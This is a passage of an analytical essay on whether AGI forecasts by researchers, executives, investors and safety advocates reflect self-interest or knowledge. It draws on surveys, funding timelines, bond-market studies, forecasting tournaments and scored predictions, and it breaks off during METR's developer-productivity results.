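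Armstrong and Sotala's study is better known for another claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this claim came from a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" marking predictions that relied on expert judgement. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the column as a record of who was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, which doesn't affect the lifespan test because that test didn't use the column.

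The correction did change the evidence on another kind of self-interest, the wish to seem relevant. Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until late in the researcher's career. After Grace reported the error, Armstrong sorted the predictors again. AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The gap could arise because AGI researchers have the most to gain from seeming relevant, or because people who expect AGI within a few decades are the most likely to study it.

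### AI researchers on their own job

People may also want their own work to be hard to replace. Some ESPAI respondents estimated when machines would be able to do each of four jobs better and more cheaply than people. The questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) lists truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, in that order. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do the salesperson's job first, then the truck driver's, then the surgeon's, and last their own job, AI researcher.

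Respondents even expected AI researchers to be automated after HLMI, although machines that can do every task better than humans could presumably do AI research. They made the same mistake about surgeons, so self-flattery can't be the whole reason. Throughout the survey, respondents gave much later dates when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. But the questions about surgeons and AI researchers had the same form, so this effect doesn't explain why respondents expected their own job to last longer than a surgeon's.

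Self-flattery may influence forecasts. When respondents named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. However, in the published questionnaire this question came right after a list that ended with "AI researcher", which may have put such jobs in people's minds. One version of the question about AI researchers was also the most skipped in the survey, which could be a sign of discomfort, but 90% of those who saw it answered.

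Knowledge of the work is just as plausible an explanation. AI researchers know how much of their time goes into choosing a question or working out why an experiment failed, but few know what can go wrong in an operation, so they may underestimate how hard a surgeon's job is to automate. They also gave fairly early dates for parts of their own work. According to Grace and colleagues, they expected that AI could replicate a published machine-learning study in about 12 years, and carry out and write up a new one of high quality in about 19. People who wanted to feel irreplaceable would probably have given later dates. Still, of the 39 tasks in the survey, only two, both in mathematics, were expected later than writing the paper.

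Respondents also revised the forecast for their own job more than the others, so whatever had made them think it was safe, they responded to evidence that it wasn't. AI Impacts reports that the date for AI researchers moved 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Among people who answered in years, Grace and colleagues found that the typical date for surgeons moved about six years earlier and the date for truck drivers hardly moved.

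They were probably still too confident, judging by OpenAI's figures on the share of its research that agents now do under human direction. Pride could have caused this error, and so could inside knowledge, since someone who knows every difficulty of a job can overestimate how long machines will take to overcome them. The error makes forecasts later, whereas critics usually accuse AI researchers of giving dates that are too early.

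### People who expect what they fear

Safety advocates offer a stronger test, because many of them expect the outcome they least want. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

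The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, so these figures include dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war. Still, the typical AI researcher in ESPAI gave only a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, of extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. That researcher also expected HLMI fourteen years later than these respondents expected AGI.

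These respondents dread AGI but expect it to be early and harmful, so a wish for it to be late or harmless can't be the main influence on their forecasts. Their dates are also much closer to those of company heads such as Demis Hassabis, who are racing to build AGI, than to the LEAP experts' median. A wish for early AGI can't explain why both the respondents and the company heads expect it early.

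The organisers didn't ask whether respondents wanted AGI, though, so it is partly an assumption that respondents dread it. One respondent did call for much more work on slowing or pausing AI, but someone who sees a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe may also look forward to what AGI could do.

Within the group, people who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk. The correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25) and, with only 59 people, just short of statistical significance. Wishful thinking would produce the opposite pattern, with the most frightened people putting AGI furthest away. An ordinary explanation for the observed pattern is that an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

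Selection probably explains the most, because safety work attracts people who already think AGI is near and dangerous, and the organisers then chose whom to invite. One critic complained that the guests largely shared one outlook and that the organisers had given them widely read memos promoting some of its priorities. The respondents' beliefs could also have shaped their preferences, since anyone who thinks AGI is near and dangerous has good reason to fear it. They may also follow AI more closely than most researchers do, but the survey didn't test whether they know more.

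Respondents may have had a strategic motive, since they knew the organisers might publish their answers and an alarming forecast can help raise money. But their spending priorities don't fit a simple appeal for funds. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI taking over, and only 15% named technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more resources. In memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people held the field back more than a shortage of money. However, advocacy and policy work came near the top of the list of areas needing more resources, and some respondents presumably do that work themselves.

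Desire could still influence forecasts in another way. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI would gain standing if it proved to be near and dangerous, and might want that vindication even while hoping the danger isn't real. Fear might also raise a forecast.

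## Do forecasts follow money?

Nobody seems to have published data comparing people's financial stakes in AI with the year they expect AGI or the risk they see in it, although money should be easier to study than desire because funding rounds and grants have dates and amounts. Surveys have asked investors what returns they expect from AI shares, and economists have looked for AI forecasts in bond prices. The evidence on executives, employees and grantees consists of little more than individual cases.

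### Forecasts before funding rounds

If executives announce early dates to raise money, the dates they give should get earlier in the months before a funding round. No systematic study of this appears to exist. The table shows what one might look like for a single company, pairing four of Dario Amodei's best-known forecasts with the next large investment in Anthropic after each.

| Date | Amodei's forecast | Next large investment |
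|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, in two or three years | Amazon, up to $4 billion, September 2023 |
| October 2024 | "Powerful AI" as early as 2026, or possibly much later | Amazon, $4 billion, November 2024 |
| January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Several investors, $3.5 billion, March 2025 |
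| January 2026 | Powerful AI in as little as one or two years, or possibly much later | Several investors, $30 billion, February 2026 |

Each forecast came less than two months before a deal, but Anthropic's frequent fundraising makes this timing less suspicious. Between August 2023 and February 2026, investors made eight commitments of at least $2 billion each to the company, and about half of all days in that period fell in the two months before one of them. Amodei also gave many other interviews, so a different choice of four could have shown a weaker pattern.

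His dates didn't move closer, either. In October 2024 the earliest year he mentioned was 2026. In January 2026, weeks before Anthropic's largest round up to then, it was 2027. A critic could answer that the date never needed to move. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) called "a few years" a convenient forecast, near enough to be tantalising but far enough off that most people will have forgotten it by the time it arrives. An executive who always says "about two years" would pass any test for changes before funding rounds.

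Even if an executive's AGI timeline clearly shortened around a funding round, that would be weak evidence that money influenced the forecast, because a better model makes investors more willing to invest and also gives the executive an honest reason to expect AGI sooner. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week before it announced its March 2025 round, and Claude Opus 4.6 a week before its February 2026 round.

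Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Demis Hassabis went from saying that AGI could be as little as ten years away to saying three to five. Google owns his laboratory, so he wasn't raising money from outside investors. Sam Altman also became more confident that winter, while OpenAI was seeking the $40 billion that it announced in March 2025. Both men had just seen the first models trained to reason at length, which could explain both changes whether or not either man was raising money. Hassabis does still compete for Google's money, however. His forecast had also lengthened again by August 2025, to five to ten years.

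### What share sales reveal

In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The sale doesn't by itself show that they didn't believe AGI was near, although that belief would have been a reason to keep their shares.

However, ordinary caution could explain the sales. Suppose an employee's entire wealth is $5 million in company shares, and the employee sees a 70% chance that they will triple and a 30% chance that they will become worthless. On average, the employee expects the shares to more than double. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, assumes that people value every doubling of their wealth equally. Under that rule, the employee should still sell 45% of the shares, or 75% if the chance of tripling were only 50%. Belief affects how much an employee sells, but so do a mortgage, a tax bill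 and a dislike of risk, and an outsider who sees only the sale can't separate these reasons.

An employee can also expect AGI without expecting their shares to gain value, for example if they think a rival will build it first or the government will take most of the profits. One who thinks AGI will kill everyone by 2030 has good reason to sell now and spend the money. Unsold shares are no easier to interpret. OpenAI had reportedly authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so about a third of that went unused. Some staff may have kept their shares out of confidence, and others to defer the tax.

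Research on ordinary investors suggests that people's holdings are a weak guide to their beliefs. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed wealthy retail investors and matched their answers with records of what they owned and traded. Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but on average the difference was small. A similar study of AI company staff would need to know when they privately expect AGI, as well as what shares they have sold.

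Shares could also change what their owners believe. In experiments with ordinary goods, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2019), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, found that owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news about an item's quality, and more pessimistic after bad news. If AI shares have the same effect, employees' AGI dates should shift more than other people's after each impressive or disappointing model, rather than being consistently earlier.

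A field experiment on climate change found even less sign that people believe what suits their investments. In *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,806 American adults and randomly assigned some of them to receive $50 or $100 of shares in either renewable energy or fossil-fuel companies. After several weeks of trading, support for climate action had risen by 0.089 standard deviations in the renewable group and 0.057 in the fossil-fuel group. Wishful thinking should have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Hanlon and colleagues think owning the shares led people to learn about the subject, and participants did get better at predicting which companies polluted most. But $100 was only about 5% of the median participant's liquid assets, whereas an AI researcher may have most of their family's wealth in one company.

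### Two people who left OpenAI

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around AGI. When he left, the company asked him to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising it. He refused, although refusing could have cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after journalists reported it. That June, he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

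If owning shares had kept his forecast early, the date should have moved later once he was ready to lose them. He also says he expected AGI by about 2029 before he joined in 2022. His date did move earlier while he worked there, but the job gave him both shares and a view of unreleased models, so either could have caused the change.

His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere about the danger. It is weaker evidence that he was right, and someone who expects AGI within three years may care less about savings than most people do. He also acquired a new stake when he founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that depends on donations and is best known for *AI 2027*. He later moved his forecast to about 2030, which went against that stake.

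Leopold Aschenbrenner published his AGI forecast before he used it to raise money for a hedge fund, so the fund's money can't have caused the forecast. He had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team. When OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The company dismissed him in April 2024, and in June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He then raised a hedge fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025.

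The order of events isn't entirely clear-cut, because he had already founded the firm and found its first backers when the essay appeared, so the essay also advertised the firm. His financial stake could matter more from now on, because his clients paid for a view that AGI is near and he might lose them if he publicly gave it up. The fund's profits won't show whether the forecast was right, since shares in chip and power companies can soar on the spending boom even if AGI takes until 2050.

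### Investors' expectations and holdings

A November 2025 survey of 2,600 American adults by the Motley Fool, a company that sells stock tips, comes closest to linking holdings with expectations. KRDO's *Retail AI investors stay bullish on AI stocks, Motley Fool survey finds* reports that 93% of those who owned AI shares were confident that companies investing heavily in AI would deliver strong long-term returns, compared with 62% of all respondents. Among owners, 55% thought AI share prices were sustainable, compared with 26% of all respondents. Owning the shares may have made people more hopeful, but people who expect high returns are also more likely to buy them. People can also expect companies to earn excellent returns from AI without expecting it ever to become general.

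People don't always know what they own. McNurney (2026), writing about a survey by the asset manager Janus Henderson, was surprised that many investors thought they had little or no money in AI. Anyone with an ordinary American index fund holds a good deal of Nvidia and Microsoft. A stake can't cause wishful thinking if the investor doesn't know about it, so a study that took holdings from brokerage records would also have to ask investors what they think they own. The survey covered 1,000 affluent Americans, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Janus Henderson*. It found that 61% expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on markets, while 67% were worried about an AI bubble or a market correction within a year.

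Professional investors' holdings also don't fully match what they say. In November 2025, fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said for the first time in two decades that companies were investing too much (Fortune, 2025). Their concern about an AI bubble rose by more than 400% in the two months to June 2026, according to *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers* (Dew, 2026). Yet the same managers had only slightly reduced their unusually large holdings of technology shares, according to *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter, 2026). Managers who sell too early lose clients to those who keep their shares, so fund managers' portfolios partly reflect fear of missing a rise.

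Few surveys ask investors about AGI itself. At a conference in late 2025, more than 300 people, mostly founders of AI companies followed by investors, answered an anonymous poll that included the year in which an expert panel would declare that AGI had arrived. The most common answer was 2030, according to The Verge. That is two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' median. The respondents had little to gain by exaggerating anonymously, so if their date is too early, sincere error is a better explanation than salesmanship. Their date could also be right, and people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to found AI companies.

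Investors who share an interest in a firm's profits can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The venture capital firm Sequoia has invested in OpenAI. Cahn, who works there, predicted in *AI in 2026* that the year would bring delays to data centres and to the AGI timeline. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, a post on the firm's website, announced that AGI was "here, now". Much of the disagreement is a matter of definition, because the second post counted agents that can work on long tasks as "functionally AGI".

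### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond buyers lose money when they are wrong about the distant future, and they gain nothing by persuading anyone that AGI is near, so bond prices might reflect a more disinterested forecast than an executive's interview does. According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), prices reflect what investors know. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that bond prices show no sign that investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

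The argument starts from saving. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then than it does now. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer more, so expecting either outcome should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard formula expresses this as

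r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold for transformative AI in the follow-up paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points.

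Actual rates were far lower. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 1.6% in May 2023 and used it as evidence for the claim in its title. Chow and colleagues concluded more cautiously that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors aren't nearly certain money will become useless to them, but only weak evidence that they don't see a moderate chance of it. Suppose they saw a 50% chance that in thirty years they would have no use for money, because they would be dead or would already have everything they wanted. A 30-year bond would lose half its value, but its yield would rise by only about 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance would add about 0.35 points, which ordinary economic news could easily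 hide.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputed the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make future money less valuable, but growth can also bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of life in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it.

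The economist Caleb Maresca's models suggest that transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI could raise rates well before any breakthrough. A later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. This could happen, for example, if the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.

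Chow and colleagues have evidence for the link between growth and interest rates, from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But that evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth of a few percentage points, in economies where most people worked for a living.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests more directly how bonds respond to AI news. It examines US government bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier. Bond investors therefore seem to react to AI progress,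 but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted.

Under a simple model, the average release led investors to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations in which investors became more hopeful about growth. The gains might go to rich people who save a lot. Or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests, the usual reading of falling yields as bad news for AI optimism may be incomplete, because faster growth would help the government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

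Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Until economists agree whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, low interest rates are poor evidence that investors expect AGI to be far off.

### Donors and the people they fund

The essay on interest rates won $50,000 from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its 2023 contest offered $225,000 for essays that could change its views on how likely AGI is by 2043 and how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2070. Most of the six winning essays argued for later dates or lower risk than people in AI safety usually estimate.

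Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for the same contest but didn't win. It argued that AGI was far away. Sanders worked at OpenAI, which profits from excitement about AGI, and the contest's donor worries about AGI, so neither Sanders's financial interest nor the wish to win the prize would lead us to expect that argument.

The contest shows the donor would pay for disagreement, but $225,000 is small compared with the hundreds of millions it has given to AI safety. A researcher deciding what to say in public would probably think more about who gets several years of salary than about who won an essay prize.

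Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the evidence on what experts believe. Besides ESPAI and LEAP, it funded the survey of economic forecasts by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Although the donor was concerned about AI, the forecasts it funded were mostly less alarming than those of its own staff. Chow and colleagues recount that in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, estimated a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, and that in 2022 she moved it to 2040. The median dates in ESPAI and LEAP were both later than 2040, though for different definitions. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 only a 14% chance. Open Philanthropy is more likely to have influenced which questions researchers ask than what experts forecast.

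None of this shows whether grants change recipients' forecasts. Nobody appears to have compared grantees' timelines or risk forecasts with those of similar researchers without grants. LEAP's category of people with ties to effective altruism doesn't separate them by who pays them. The donor publishes its grants with names and dates, but there is no record of what the recipients believed before they received the money.

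### Companies that fund academics

Academics also have funders, many of them AI companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's support for universities with that of the tobacco industry, which had paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. At four leading North American universities, they found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They were concerned that such money affects which questions academics study, especially in AI ethics.

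Later work suggests that these ties have grown. Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues reported in 2023 that industry's presence in natural language processing research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. The same year, Nur Ahmed and colleagues wrote in *Science* that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. All three studies measure money, jobs or authorship, not when researchers expect AGI or how dangerous they think it is.

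Company funding of academics affects how to read the surveys that compare employers. ESPAI classed professors as academics even if Google funded their laboratories. If company money shifts forecasts in one direction, it would shift those of some academics as well as those of industry staff, and comparing the two groups would understate the difference between people who receive the money and people who don't.

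## Whose forecasts came true, and does sharing information close the gap?

If the engineer at the AI company expects AGI in three years because of things the professor doesn't know, the engineer's forecasts for the next year or two should be more accurate than the professor's. Their predicted dates for AGI should also move closer together if they tell each other everything they know. Wishful thinking would give us no reason to expect either result, because hoping for something doesn't make a person better at predicting it, and new facts may not change a forecast that depends on hope.

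Researchers have tested both whose forecasts came true and whether sharing information closes the gap, but mostly with experts and superforecasters rather than people who own AI shares. The experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters did. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because AI progressed faster than nearly everyone predicted, so anyone who leaned towards fast progress looks well informed. Months of discussion changed few people's minds about risk.

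### Experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on a particular threat to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. For four tests of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

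| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had, as the information explanation predicts. But these four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

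Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, the experts had no such lead. Those answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but someone with valuable inside knowledge should still beat them.

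The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and views on existential risk, so people who expect a catastrophe have so far forecast about as well as people who don't. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

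### A worried group's predictions for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict what would happen in 2025. The AI Digest, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were fairly new to the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

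Critics say people like these exaggerate how fast AI is moving. If the critics are right, and these people believe their own claims, their predictions for a single year should have been too high.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
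| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

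On four of the five benchmarks, AI did at least slightly better than these forecasters expected. The forecasters also underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was already out of date. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would have led to $19 billion at most.

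Respondents weren't consistently alarmist about danger either. The survey asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise in each of four areas. Respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would go from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reach high, which it did. (OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion.) Some had expected the company to avoid admitting to such a risk, but more of the error seems to come from doubting that a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

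The one large overestimate concerned public opinion. People who want the public to take AI's dangers seriously predicted that far more Americans would do so than actually did. Wishful thinking could explain this, although some respondents argued that job losses would force people to pay attention, which reflects fear as much as hope.

Among the survey's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so the results don't support the idea that they expected HLMI early because they knew more. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, however, so this comparison is little evidence about people who expect AGI in 2080.

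The data contain one clear sign that information matters. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for that benchmark was well below the eventual score, and afterwards it was slightly above it. An OpenAI employee who had seen o3's results early would have had an advantage over the other respondents only until the day of the announcement.

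### The LEAP panel and the Riemann hypothesis

Most of the LEAP panel's forecasts are for dates still years away, but one about the length of task that AI can complete is nearly due. METR measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and estimating how an AI agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An "80% time horizon" of two hours means the agent should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person two hours.

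On 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how high this figure would get by the end of the year, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year.

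The measurement is imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The superforecasters' six-minute lead is therefore too small to show that they forecast better. But raising the horizons would leave the panel's forecasts even further below them. The three groups' answers fell within half an hour of each other, so whatever professional knowledge or financial stakes the experts had made little difference to this forecast.

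LEAP's members disagreed more about when AI would reach a longer target, an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert expected it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If AI reaches it before 2028, the superforecasters, who have no professional stake in AI, will have been closer than the experts.

The panel also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved when the panel answered in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037.

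On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the next day that the proof had passed their checks. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but anyone can run the code to check the proof without having to trust the company.

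Despite the proof, LEAP's 2027 question may well resolve as "no". Under the panel's rules, a solution counts only once the Clay institute reports it, and Clay requires at least two years to pass after publication. Five mathematicians must also judge whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained that he had noticed the two-year rule and gave the 2027 deadline only a 2% chance. He may score very well for 2027 even though the proof arrived a year before the deadline. Some panellists also gave low probabilities for 2030 because of this rule, so 20% understates how likely they thought an AI proof was.

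We learn more from the panellists' reasons than from their scores. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that his lab and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited this as strong evidence. Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say, and one cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

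On this question, people who believed an executive with an obvious stake came closer to the truth than those who believed a mathematician without one. Hassabis was not exactly right, though, so panellists who trusted him got a good forecast partly by luck. The press later identified his problem as the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow, whereas Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis at a rival company.

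Other forecasters were as cautious as the panel. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, and it is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

### What executives predicted

The table scores ten of the best-known dated predictions by four executives. Five have come due.

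| Executive and date | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | A model that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably met |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | His laboratory and its partners solve a Millennium problem | July 2026 | Missed |
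| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI builds an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI may raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |
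| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

Some of these scores are debatable. Today's models can discuss almost any subject for an hour, but an attentive judge familiar with their typical responses might still identify one as an AI. Amodei's prediction about code failed for the software industry as a whole, but he said in autumn 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic. Musk called his prediction "increasingly likely" rather than certain.

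All three misses were too early, as we would expect if hope or fundraising had biased them. The panels have mostly predicted too late. Hassabis's prediction was still closer than the median expert's. His deadline passed about four months before Alpöge's proof, while the median expert's answers reached an even chance of success only more than a decade after it.

Altman's forecast of a research intern was partly a plan, since OpenAI set the budget and the deadline and decided what counted as an intern. Meeting the goal shows that the company can plan a year ahead, but it's weaker evidence about Altman's date for AGI, which depends on problems that perhaps nobody knows how to solve yet. OpenAI's next goal, a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test.

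Ten predictions are also very few, and they are probably bolder than the executives' others, because journalists and critics remember bold dates best.

### How much developers thought AI helped them

Benchmarks don't directly measure how useful AI is in practice. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. It also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

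| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

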